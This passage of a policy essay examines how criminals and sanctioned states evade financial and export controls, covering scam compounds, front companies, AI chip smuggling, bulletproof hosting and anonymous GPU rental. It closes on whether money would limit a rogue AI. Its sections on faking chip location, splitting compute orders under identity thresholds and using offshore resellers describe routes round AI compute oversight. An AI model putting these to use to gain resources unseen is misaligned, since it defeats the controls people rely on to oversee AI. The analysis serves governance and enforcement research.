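Scam compound operators often seem to move before or during a raid. Daily Maverick's *Amnesty says Cambodia scam centres still operating despite crackdowns* (2026) reports that survivors told Amnesty International their captors had moved them across the country during the crackdown. Amnesty also saw signs of collusion between managers and police. Cambodia rejected the findings as selective and one-sided. Tech Policy Press' *Amid Crackdown, Few Signs of a Slowdown in Scam Compounds* reports that after Myanmar's military raided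 KK Park, one of the best-known compounds, a worker said its operators had already rented another building nearby.

The FATF's November 2026 report describes a shift to smaller, more mobile scam operations, according to *Anti-Money Laundering Watchdog FATF Targets Scam Compounds* (Muncaster, 2026). Scammers now work from rented rooms, flats, coffee shops and even moving vehicles. This makes them harder to find. It probably also costs them more per worker, since a large compound can share guards and internet connections, but nobody seems to have measured the difference in cost.

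The FATF therefore wants countries to focus less on the buildings and more on the leaders, recruiters and services behind them. It also wants authorities to act faster across borders, because the first 24 to 72 hours after a scam are critical for freezing the money. A gang can move its workers to another town quite easily, but it still has to collect money from its victims.

### Customers who did nothing wrong

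Financial controls can also displace honest people. In "de-risking", banks drop a whole group of customers, such as money-transfer companies or charities, instead of judging each one separately. If a bank earns $5,000 a year from a small money-transfer company but would spend $8,000 to check the account properly, it will close the account even with no reason to suspect the company.

The company's customers still have families to support, so some will turn to unlicensed hawala brokers, as Lindley expected in countries with strict licensing rules. The authorities can then no longer see these honest payments, and criminals using the same brokers have more transactions to hide among. The sanctions on Tornado Cash had the opposite effect, because many ordinary users left, leaving thieves with less cover.

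*Unintended Consequences of Anti–Money Laundering Policies for Poor Countries* warns that the rules can keep people out of the financial system and slow economic growth. Colombia's crackdown did some of this damage, because banks that lost deposits lent less. Slutzky and colleagues found that sales fell by an extra 9% at small firms whose banks were one standard deviation more dependent on deposits from drug-trafficking areas.

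This kind of harm isn't inevitable. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) found that stricter enforcement in the United States also hurt small banks, especially in counties more exposed to money laundering. But large banks expanded in those counties, total lending fell no more than elsewhere, and small businesses grew. Honest borrowers can benefit from displacement too, if another bank will serve them.

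### When does closing a channel work?

Closing a channel works best when there are few substitutes. If the drug gangs in the first example could find brokers for only $40 million, and had to pay them 15%, the closure would stop $60 million and raise the cost of moving the rest by $4.8 million. Sellers of counterfeit pills also had few substitutes, because few banks would process their card payments. But gangs can usually find another broker, sanctioned states can reroute trade, and hosting companies can reopen under new names.

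Closing several channels together also helps. Tax evaders moved money to havens that had no treaty with their home country. By mid-2011 the havens had agreed to only about a tenth of the roughly 11,000 treaties needed to cover every country. A haven also had an incentive to sign only the required 12 treaties, because it could then attract money from havens that signed more. Johannesen and Zucman therefore favour one agreement that all havens join at once.

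Even when substitutes are plentiful, the police can make people afraid to use them. A drug seller who loses a market can open an account on another one the same day, but after the police secretly ran the Hansa market, sellers had to wonder whether they were running the next one too. The Hansa investigation took about a year, while an ordinary closure interrupts trade for only about nine days on average. Such a long investigation is hard to justify by the lost trade alone, but Hansa also gave the police information on thousands of users.

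## How do sanctioned states buy controlled goods through front companies?

Sanctioned states usually buy through a front company, which does or appears to do real business and hides the true buyer. The front company orders from an ordinary supplier, names a harmless customer as the user, and sends the goods on to the state. Governments have rarely stopped this trade, but they have made it slower and more expensive. How much that matters depends on what the state is buying.

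Export controls require a licence to sell certain goods to certain countries or customers. Many of these goods are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls.

### From Brooklyn to Russia

Nikolay Goltsev, a Canadian, bought American electronics for sanctioned Russian companies, some of them military. A court sentenced him to 40 months in prison in January 2025. The Department of Justice's *Canadian National Sentenced to 40 Months in Prison* describes a fairly typical scheme:

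1. **The need.** Russian companies wanted American components that they couldn't legally import. Intelligence services may learn of such a need, but there is no transaction yet for anyone to check.
2. **The front company.** Goltsev ordered through two companies in Brooklyn. To the manufacturers these looked like domestic sales, so the main obstacle was the sellers' own customer checks.
3. **The false end user.** In February 2023 Goltsev told a co-defendant to write something "more substantial" to an American supplier so that it would stop asking questions. The co-defendant suggested naming a Chinese end user, and Goltsev agreed. A more suspicious seller could have ended the deal here.
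4. **The payment.** Goltsev's wife laundered the scheme's money. A bank could have noticed payments that didn't fit the companies' business.
5. **Transshipment.** The goods went to front companies in Turkey, Hong Kong, India, China and the United Arab Emirates, which sent them on to Russia. Customs officers could have stopped them on the way out, if they had known which boxes to open.
6. **Delivery.** Some of the components turned up in Russian weapons and intelligence equipment in Ukraine. Investigators can trace such parts back to the seller, but only after Russia has used them.

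One of the Brooklyn companies made hundreds of shipments to Russia, worth over $7 million. The government seized about $1.68 million in connection with the scheme, or roughly a quarter of the value of those shipments. That share is much higher than Europol's figure of 1.1% for criminal proceeds in general, but the seizure didn't recover the components.

### Who notices?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many cases begin with a tip, a bank's report or a seller's doubts. Court cases wouldn't show this, because so few violations reach court. *Detecting, Investigating and Prosecuting Export Control Violations* (Bauer and Bromley, 2019) found that several EU countries had little or no experience of investigating or prosecuting such violations.

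The best figures are for banks. In June 2022 FinCEN and BIS asked American financial institutions to watch for Russian attempts to evade export controls. FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* counted 333 reports in response by July 2023, covering almost $1 billion in suspicious activity. That total includes attempted payments and some double counting from repeat reports on the same customers.

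An American manufacturer of parts for moving fluids received payments from Russia until October 2022, and then began receiving them from a company in Central Asia. A bank could see this change of customer, but in most of the reports the payment details didn't specify the goods, so banks had to work out the customer's industry from other information.

A Commerce Department official quoted by FinCEN said that the reports had helped start investigations and blacklist companies, but gave no numbers. *Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Vlasyuk, 2024) proposes giving banks a formal role in monitoring trade in controlled goods and blocking illicit deals. Banks have a poor record of spotting unknown criminals from their payments, so this would probably work best if governments also gave them the names of suspect buyers.

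### A. Q. Khan's network

Spies uncovered the most damaging procurement network on record, that of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked in the Netherlands for a company that helped develop centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. He took designs and knowledge of the suppliers back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. The network that supplied Pakistan later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

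The Libyan order followed much the same steps as Goltsev's. Khan's associate in Dubai, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, arranged for a Malaysian engineering company to make centrifuge components, with a Dubai company as the customer. The manufacturer said it had understood the parts were for the oil and gas industry. It is hard to tell what a single metal part is for, and Malaysia didn't pass a comprehensive export-control law until 2010.

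In October 2003 American and British intelligence arranged for a German-owned ship, the BBC China, to divert to the Italian port of Taranto. Inspectors found centrifuge parts on board, bound for Libya. Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television two months later. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, said that spies had penetrated the network over several years. The network could go on selling while the spies watched it.

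The controls didn't stop Pakistan from getting the bomb, but they may have slowed other countries down. Iran obtained centrifuge drawings from the network in 1987 but didn't announce that it had enriched uranium until 2006, and Libya never got a working plant. Technical difficulties and politics also caused delays, so not all of the lost time was due to the controls.

### Russia's chips and machine tools

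After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a coalition including the United States, the EU, Britain and Japan restricted exports of the goods that Russian weapons makers need most, including chips and ball bearings. The KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics produced the main studies of the results.

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) found that Russia's imports of these goods fell from an average of $1.04 billion a month before the sanctions to $565 million a month in March–July 2022. They recovered to $932 million a month in January–October 2023, only 10% below the pre-sanctions average.

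Even that 10% may overstate the controls' effect. Russia stocked up before the invasion, importing $1.59 billion a month in the last quarter of 2021. Without that quarter, the earlier average falls to about $890 million a month, and imports in 2023 were about 5% above it.

The institute's later study, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026), is more favourable, finding that imports had fallen by more than half for an extended period. But it relies on what other countries report selling to Russia. Risinger and colleagues warn that this undercounts the trade, partly because those countries have reason to hide it. The 2024 study used records of individual Russian imports, which have been incomplete since 2023, but its figures for that year are probably more accurate than the later study's.

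#### What Russia pays

Trade totals in dollars don't separate higher prices from larger quantities. BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, reported in 2025 that the prices China charged Russia for export-controlled goods rose by 87% on average between 2021 and 2024, while prices of the same goods for other buyers rose by 9%.

Risinger and Hilgenstock (2026), in the next edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, estimated that by 2025 Russia was paying China about 300% more than China's other customers paid, or four times as much. This roughly agrees with BOFIT's result, although BOFIT measured a change and KSE measured a level. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021. The premium doubled in 2023 and then kept rising, so it can't have been much above 150% before 2023. Russia therefore went from paying at most about 2.5 times what others paid to paying four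 times as much, an increase of at least about 60%. BOFIT's figures imply an increase of 72% (1.87 ÷ 1.09).

Across all its suppliers, Russia has paid a premium of less than 50% over world prices for most of the war, even though China supplies about three quarters of the goods. This is smaller than Russia's premium over what China charges other customers, partly because the benchmarks differ. If China sells a part to most customers for $1, the world average price is $3, and Russia pays China $4, then Russia pays 300% more than China's other customers but only 33% more than the world price. Some of the gap between the two premiums may also reflect quality, if Russian factories order better versions than China's typical customer does. The premium over world prices is therefore a better guide to what the controls cost Russia, and it appears to have declined recently.

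Dividing the total value of imports by their price gives the quantity. The table shows how much Russia would be getting, compared with before the war, if controls had raised its prices by 25% or 50%.

| Change in the value of imports | Quantity if prices rose 25% | Quantity if prices rose 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Up 5% (2023, leaving out the stockpiling) | 84% | 70% |
| Down 10% (2023, all earlier months) | 72% | 60% |
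| Down 50% (later, from partners' reports) | 40% | 33% |

By every estimate, Russia's supply fell, and the war has increased its needs. But the estimates vary too widely to tell whether Russia lost a sixth of its supply or two thirds.

The effect also varies by product. Russia has struggled to replace its former suppliers of the most sensitive chips. It now gets many of these chips through Hong Kong, which probably re-exports Western products at a mark-up. Russia still depended on chips from coalition countries in early 2024. Of the roughly 2,800 foreign parts that Ukraine had identified in Russian weapons by then, 95% came from companies based in those countries and only 4% from China.

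Computer-controlled machine tools, which cut metal precisely enough for weapons, are the only group of these goods whose imports have risen. Russia used to buy most of them from coalition countries and now has little alternative to China. In 2025 it paid a premium of close to 300% for the Chinese machines.

#### Pressure on the banks

Payment sanctions have probably added to the cost. *The Effects of Economic Sanctions on Russia* (Simola, 2026) cites research which found that these sanctions made international transactions nearly impossible or very expensive for sanctioned Russian banks.

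Threatening foreign banks can work quickly. In 2023 India sold Russia at most about $10 million a month of one group of controlled electronics. In July 2024 a senior US Treasury official reportedly warned Indian banks about handling such trade. Sales still reached $137 million in August, making India the second-largest supplier after China, but fell to $7 million by September. The delay is consistent with the warning having worked, because trade contracts take time to wind down.

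Russia's purchases from China were harder to disrupt. In December 2023 the United States authorised sanctions on foreign banks that served Russia's military industry, but the premium Russia paid on those purchases didn't rise sharply in response.

### Smuggling AI chips to China

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. The best-known, Nvidia's GPUs, sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

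In December 2025 American prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper. According to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a Houston company and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million wired from China helped pay for the scheme.

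Prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, and allege that people in the scheme bought chips through stand-ins, replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company, and declared the goods as ordinary computer parts. The Wire China reports that Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and that the government had decided that same day to let Nvidia sell China one of the smuggled models.

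A larger case followed in March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the American server maker Supermicro, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw. Prosecutors alleged that the three caused the sale of about $2.5 billion worth of servers to a South-East Asian company acting as a front for buyers in China, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Servers worth $510 million, sold in about three weeks in spring 2025, allegedly went to China.

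Supermicro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, but according to the indictment, Liaw and a colleague got the holds lifted. Compliance staff's doubts are of limited use if the people who profit from a sale can overrule them. The front company also allegedly produced false leases to show that it had room for the servers, and the conspirators allegedly filled warehouses with non-working replicas to show inspectors. Supermicro wasn't charged, and said the defendants had deceived it. It still had reason to care, since its shares fell about 12% after the arrests, Fortune (2026) reported.

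#### How many chips?

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. It extrapolated from public reports of smuggling, and the range is wide because nobody knows what share of the deals become public.

The Supermicro case allows a rough check of the think tank's range. At an assumed price of $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, $2.5 billion of sales would be about 60,000 chips. Some of those sales came after 2024 and the allegations remain unproven, but if they are even roughly right, the bottom of the range looks too low.

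Legal sales were much larger. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that the research firm SemiAnalysis expected Nvidia to deliver about a million H20 chips to China that year. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with the export rules of the time. The median estimate of smuggled chips, 140,000, is about 14% of that number. But an H100 does nearly seven times as many calculations per second as an H20, so if all the smuggled chips were H100s, they would have had nearly as much raw processing power as the legal chips. This comparison somewhat overstates the importance of smuggling, because not every smuggled chip was an H100 and the H20 is relatively better at running finished models than at training new ones.

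Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, according to PBS News. His statement leaves little dispute that smuggling happens, but it doesn't narrow the range of estimates of how much.

### Can chips report where they are?

Buyers would find it harder to hide behind a false end user if chips reported their location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a way to locate chips using the secret key built into each advanced chip. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the reply takes.

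Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

A slow reply proves much less, since the chip may have a poor connection. An owner can also use an unusually fast private line to make a chip look closer than it is, if the test assumes ordinary internet speeds. Anyone who takes control of the trusted server can fake the measurement. The method also can't track a chip while it is boxed for shipping, so it would detect a diversion in transit only when the chip failed to report from its approved destination.

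It would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year to run its servers. These costs are at most about 0.5% of the value of the servers in the Supermicro case. Nvidia has confirmed it is developing a version.

They also propose asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips within a day or two. If an owner has secretly sold 10% of its chips, a request for 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one missing chip (1 − 0.9³⁰). This would make warehouses full of replicas much less useful, provided the officials receiving the chips check that they are genuine.

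The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify that nobody has diverted them. A House committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. The chip industry's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia staff privately told him that the company could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not put this in writing.

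The bill may be weaker than it sounds. The Commerce Department could choose from several methods, including location signals and periodic inspections, and the committee's version gives it up to a year to impose a requirement. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise owners can prepare for them. The alleged replicas in the Supermicro case support this argument.

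In November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress was considering adding to its annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills. The Chip Security Act is probably one of them. The main one would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months. None of the three had become law by 5 December.

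### Failure, or a costly success?

One common view is that export controls fail because sanctioned states still get the goods. Pakistan built a bomb, and by Ukrainian estimates Russia's missile production rose from about 50 a month in 2022 to about 115 at the end of 2023. Another common view is that controls work because they make the goods arrive late, at high prices and in smaller numbers, so Russia might have built more missiles without the controls.

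Both can be true of the same shipment. The harm that higher prices, smaller quantities and delays do to the buyer's plans is what matters, and it differs between missiles, centrifuges and AI chips.

If a $1 million missile contains $10,000 worth of foreign chips, quadrupling the price of the chips makes the missile only 3% more expensive, which is too little to matter to a government at war. A shortage would do more harm, because the missile is useless without its chips, but shortages are hard to cause when a few suitcases can hold enough chips for many missiles. The high prices Russia pays are therefore good evidence that controls obstruct the trade, but only weak evidence that Russia builds fewer missiles as a result.

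AI chips are a better target for controls than missile parts or centrifuges. They make up much of the cost of an AI data centre, so if their price rises by 50%, the same chip budget buys a third less computing power. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips, which are harder to hide than missile parts. Delay also hurts the buyer more, because an AI chip that arrives two years late may be a generation behind, while a late centrifuge still enriches uranium just as well.

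The controls on AI chips should therefore be among the most effective, but that depends on how well they are enforced. If prosecutors are right about Supermicro, $510 million of servers got through in a few weeks. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries instead of smuggling them.

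## Can someone rent servers and AI chips without being identified?

Renting an ordinary server without giving a real name is easy, because many firms rent them out and some promise to ignore the police. Small amounts of AI computing power are available on similar terms. A large cluster of linked AI chips is much harder to rent anonymously because few firms offer one, though a front company could still sign the contract.

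### How bulletproof hosting works

Bulletproof hosting companies rent out servers and knowingly ignore or resist abuse complaints and police requests. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, advertised its services on crime forums for "all illegal/black hat activities", according to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. American officials say it kept serving a customer who distributed images of child abuse, even after authorities in Germany, Canada and Australia complained.

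A host needs computers and a block of internet addresses. Regional registries allocate the addresses, and holders can lease them out. Complaints about an address usually go to the company that holds it, so a host with its own addresses can ignore the complaints. But other networks can then block all of its addresses at once, and the companies that connect it to the internet may disconnect it. *CyberBunker 2.0* (2021) describes how some hosts responded by renting servers from legitimate companies and passing them on to criminals, which hides the abuse among ordinary traffic. Many bulletproof hosts now own no servers and act only as marketplaces, according to Trend Micro's *The Hacker Infrastructure and Underground Hosting*.

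A hosting company, its owners, its servers and its customers can all be in different countries. In an interview quoted in Correctiv's *Hacks and propaganda* (2024), Ivan Neculiti, the Moldovan founder of the host Stark Industries, said that anyone who rents a server in Norway is "a Norwegian to the online world" and has nothing to do with sanctions. Operators often stay in Russia, out of reach of Western police, but they can still be arrested there. In April 2025, a Moscow court ordered the detention of the chief executive of Aeza, another large host, in a drug-trafficking case, The Insider reported.

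Customers often pay in cryptocurrency, which avoids a card check but leaves a public record. TRM Labs used that record to work out who had paid Virtualine, a bulletproof hosting provider, in 2026. A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments, a sextortion scheme for nearly 17% and a cryptocurrency mixer for almost 13%, according to Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*.

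### The accounts of a seized host

In May 2018 Dutch and Thai police closed MaxiDed, a major bulletproof host, and seized its servers. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) analysed its internal records from January 2011 onwards. The data are probably genuine, because the seized records matched what Dutch police had intercepted while tapping the system for over two years.

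MaxiDed was a marketplace where fourteen outside merchants offered servers that they could rent from ordinary hosting companies. MaxiDed found the customers, took their money in advance and kept 20%. The customers didn't know the merchants existed. More than 308,000 accounts had registered, but most seem to have been artificial, and only 6,782 ever bought a server. About two thirds of these buyers bought at least one server whose listing openly allowed some kind of abuse.

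Permission for abuse was cheap. The median virtual server (a share of a physical machine) cost $35 a month if abuse was allowed and $25 if it wasn't. The medians for a whole machine were $146 and $95. Only servers for the riskiest uses cost much more, at a median of $174 a month, compared with $50 for all servers that didn't allow abuse.

The hosting company could still close one of these "bulletproof" servers if it noticed the abuse, and the customer got no refund. Customers with the riskiest activities therefore rented for about a month at a time. About 19% of their servers closed early, with a median loss of six days. Closures thus cost these customers roughly 4% of what they had paid (0.19 × 6 ÷ 31), which is too little to deter many criminals.

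MaxiDed took in $3.4 million over seven years and paid out $3.1 million to merchants and hosting companies. The remaining $280,000 had to cover staff and offices, and the business lost money in its last two years. Its owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing site that made about $4.4 million and was a major hub for child abuse material. DepFile rented its servers through MaxiDed and never paid the bill, which reached about $400,000. The owners may have valued MaxiDed mainly as a source of free servers.

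Noroozian and colleagues looked for points where pressure could have stopped the business.

| Possible chokepoint | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| Hosting companies | Merchants used 394. Fifteen supplied half of the abuse-tolerant servers sold, but hundreds of others could replace them |
| Merchants | Two made 70% of the sales, but outsiders couldn't identify them |
| Payment services | PayPal became hard to use in 2015, and MaxiDed moved towards cryptocurrency |
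| Blocklists | They caught only a small fraction of the abuse |
| Operating costs | Profits were so thin that a small rise could have sunk the business |
| The marketplace itself | Police closed it, but such operations are rare and hard to repeat |

The hosting companies are the clearest failure. Even if each of the 394 independently had a 99% chance of turning a merchant away, the chance that all of them would do so is only 2%. This supports the earlier finding from the spam trade that web hosting is a poor chokepoint.

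Noroozian and colleagues were more hopeful about raising costs. A 9% increase would have wiped out MaxiDed's profit, but only if the company couldn't have charged more, and some of its customers were already paying several times the ordinary price. If every bulletproof host faced the same extra cost, they would probably pass most of it on to customers. An operator like DepFile's, who profits from a separate crime, might also keep a hosting business going at a loss. The researchers' other suggestion, making prosecution a credible threat, seems better because charging customers more wouldn't keep an operator out of prison.

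### What sanctions have done since 2025

Western governments have recently tried sanctions. In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had served the ransomware group LockBit. Dutch police took 127 of its servers offline the same week, so the sanctions weren't the only pressure on it.

A hosting company can evade sanctions if nobody seizes its servers. The United States sanctioned one such company, Aeza, in July 2025. Aeza then rebranded and moved infrastructure through front companies such as Hypercore, according to officials cited in Digital Watch's *Trilateral sanctions target Media Land for supporting ransomware groups*. The United States and Britain didn't sanction Hypercore until 19 November, more than four months later. Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that investigates online disinformation, told VSquare that such infrastructure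 moves to new companies within days of American sanctions. The EU had not sanctioned Aeza, so it could go on operating in Europe.

On the same day in November, the three governments sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host, along with three of its leaders and three related businesses, according to AP's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025). The Record reported that one of the leaders allegedly collected customers' payments. Britain's National Crime Agency, in *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (2025), predicted that the measures would make it harder for criminals to plan, launch and profit from their schemes, but sanctions don't by themselves disconnect a server in Russia.

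The best-documented case is Stark Industries, which appeared two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and became a major source of attacks on European websites. The dates below come mostly from Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead*.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Blocks of Stark's Russian addresses pass to UFO Hosting, a Russian company registered in February |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe reports, from a leaked document, that the EU plans to sanction Stark's owners |
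| 13–16 May | PQ Hosting Plus, newly registered as a network operator, takes over Stark's network |
| 20 May | The EU sanctions Stark, Ivan Neculiti and his brother Iurie |
| 29 May | The business reappears as THE.Hosting, under a Dutch company called WorkTitans that presents itself as a recruitment firm |
| 18 May 2026 | Dutch investigators arrest two men and seize more than 800 servers |

Recorded Future found that the sanctions caused no significant or lasting disruption. Stark's owners had 12 days' public warning and may have expected trouble even earlier. The sanctions also didn't list Stark's parent company or MIRhosting, a Dutch firm that supplied one of Stark's two main internet connections, as KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) pointed out. The business therefore seems to have stayed online under new names for almost exactly a year.

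The loss of its machines finally interrupted the hosting business. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reports that THE.Hosting's customers were told the data on their servers could not be recovered. The two men arrested were MIRhosting's owner, Andrey Nesterenko, and Youssef Zinad, who controlled WorkTitans with him. Nesterenko denies evading sanctions and says the hardware and customers had moved to WorkTitans before the EU acted. The sanctions still mattered because both men are charged with making resources available to a sanctioned business, and without the listing Dutch prosecutors would have needed a different charge.

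In October 2026 the FBI seized Virtualine's main domain name. TRM Labs warned that losing a domain makes a service harder to find but doesn't show that the operator has stopped or that customers have lost their servers. Domain names are also cheap to replace. The same week, Dutch police announced that they had seized dozens of servers from another host in the province of Limburg and obtained information on more than 3,000 of its customers (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*). Obtaining customer information may do more lasting damage than seizing a domain name, because customers who learn that a host has exposed them have a reason to distrust the next one.

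### Renting AI chips

AI systems can use ordinary servers for many tasks, but running or training a large model takes specialised chips, usually GPUs. The table compares the main ways to get access to them. The identity checks listed are typical, but they vary between firms.

| Seller | What the customer usually provides | What is on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Large cloud companies | Name, payment card and telephone number, and a negotiated contract for large orders | Anything from one chip to very large linked clusters |
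| Small GPU renters | Email address and payment, sometimes in cryptocurrency | Single machines and smaller clusters |
| Decentralised GPU markets | Often only a cryptocurrency wallet | Scattered machines belonging to many owners |
| Model access for cryptocurrency | A wallet, in some cases without an account | Answers from a model that the seller runs |

A payment card is limited evidence of who a customer is, because the cloud company relies on whatever the card's issuer knows about the holder, and the card may be stolen. Large cloud companies also tend to limit how many GPUs a new customer can rent. These limits are meant mainly to prevent fraud and unpaid bills, not to control AI, but they also make it harder to get a lot of computing power quickly.

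Decentralised GPU markets match people who own chips with people who want to rent them, and handle payment in cryptocurrency. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) recommends such markets for AI agents because central cloud companies require human payment methods. These markets are much smaller than they appear. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) reports that the network io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 are active on a typical day. The larger number includes old registrations and fake devices that flooded the network in 2024.

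For comparison, Wu found that 11 publicly listed bitcoin-mining companies, which are only a small part of the AI industry, had committed about 2,700 megawatts of electrical capacity to AI. If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including cooling, that is enough for about 1.35 million chips, nearly 200 times the number of active devices on io.net.

Subsidies also support much of the decentralised supply. Chutes, the leading part of a network called Bittensor, pays chip owners 20 to 40 times as much in newly issued tokens as it earns from customers. If the tokens lost their value, many owners would probably rent their chips to someone else.

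The machines in these markets are also spread across the internet, which makes it hard to train one large model on them. Chips in training have to exchange data constantly, normally over very fast links inside one building. But this barrier is weakening. In early 2026, more than 70 independent operators jointly trained Covenant-72B, a language model that Wu says matched commercially used open-weight models on standard tests. It was the largest training run of its kind, but still far smaller than that of a leading model.

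A customer can avoid the need for chips by buying a model's answers instead. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026), a speculative design paper, cites Venice.ai as a service that sells access to open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. The customer has much less control than when renting a machine, because the seller chooses the models and can stop providing the service. Customers who have their own model still need a machine to run it on.

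Buyers usually rent large linked clusters through negotiated contracts, such as Microsoft's $9.7 billion agreement with the former bitcoin miner IREN. The seller will know the name of the company that signs, but that company may be a front, as prosecutors allege in the Supermicro case.

### Proposals to identify cloud customers

Unlike banks, cloud companies in most countries have no general legal duty to identify their customers. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed such a duty for the United States. It would cover only customers who used enough computing power to develop the most advanced models, and the government would adjust that threshold over time. Cloud companies would check who these customers were, keep records and report high-risk ones. Egan and Heim saw an advantage over controls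 on chip sales, because a cloud company can cut off a customer's access at any time, while a chip can't easily be recalled once it is sold.

The US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule in January 2024. It would have made American cloud companies and their foreign resellers identify every foreign customer, however little the customer rented, and the beneficial owners of any customer that was a company. Cloud companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

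The rule was broad because it began as a measure against hackers. Its identity checks were based on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, and its AI reporting on one President Biden signed in 2023. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule. This removed the basis for the AI reporting but not for the identity checks.

Since then, American policy has focused more on China's access to chips. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned cloud companies that they might need a licence to let customers train models for military-intelligence or weapons purposes in China and certain other countries. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to chips that foreigners use over the internet. Companies can't comply with such rules without knowing who their customers are,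 though neither measure imposes a general identity check.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a system that would let governments halt dangerous AI training worldwide. It would combine know-your-customer checks on buyers of computing power with a global register of chips, checks on where chips are, and limits built into the hardware. The plan is far more ambitious than the American proposals, and the researchers accept that some of the hardware isn't ready.

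#### Privacy and cost

Many people have honest reasons to rent a server anonymously, such as running a website that their government dislikes. Identity records can also leak. The Commerce Department's version of identity checks would have applied to Americans too, because a cloud company has to check all its customers to find out which ones are foreign.

The burden of identity checks depends on the threshold for requiring them. If a proper check costs $100, that is nearly three months' rent for one of MaxiDed's $35 servers, so a rule covering every server would be a heavy burden on small hosts and their customers. The same $100 is trivial for someone spending $14 million to train a model. Egan and Heim's narrower scheme therefore answers both objections much better than the Commerce Department's, but it would do nothing about ordinary servers used for cybercrime.

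#### Splitting an order between accounts

A threshold gives customers a reason to stay below it. A commonly proposed threshold is 10²⁵ calculations for a single training run. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so reaching the threshold would take about 3,200 chips running for three months. At $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $14 million.

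A customer could split the order between ten accounts with 320 chips each. Training would still require fast links between the chips, so a cloud company might notice that ten supposedly unrelated customers wanted their machines wired together. Using ten different companies would avoid this, though it would slow the training. But copies of a finished model don't need to communicate, so someone who only wants to run them can spread them over as many accounts as they like. A threshold of this kind is therefore much better at detecting training than use.

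#### Foreign providers and resellers

Customers can avoid identity checks by renting from a company in another country, as tax evaders moved their deposits to havens without a treaty. This is a nearly decisive objection to checks on ordinary servers, because any country can host them. It is weaker for large clusters of AI chips, because very few companies make the chips. The United States could let foreign cloud companies buy the chips only if they identify their customers, but it would have to check that they did.

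Resellers also limit what identity checks can reveal. If all 394 companies that supplied MaxiDed had checked their customers' passports, they would have learned the names of a few merchants, but not of the thousands of people who used the servers. Investigators could at least have questioned the merchants, two of whom made most of the sales. To identify the users, a duty to check identities would have to cover every reseller in the chain, including those whose business depends on not checking.

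## Would money be the limiting resource for a rogue AI?

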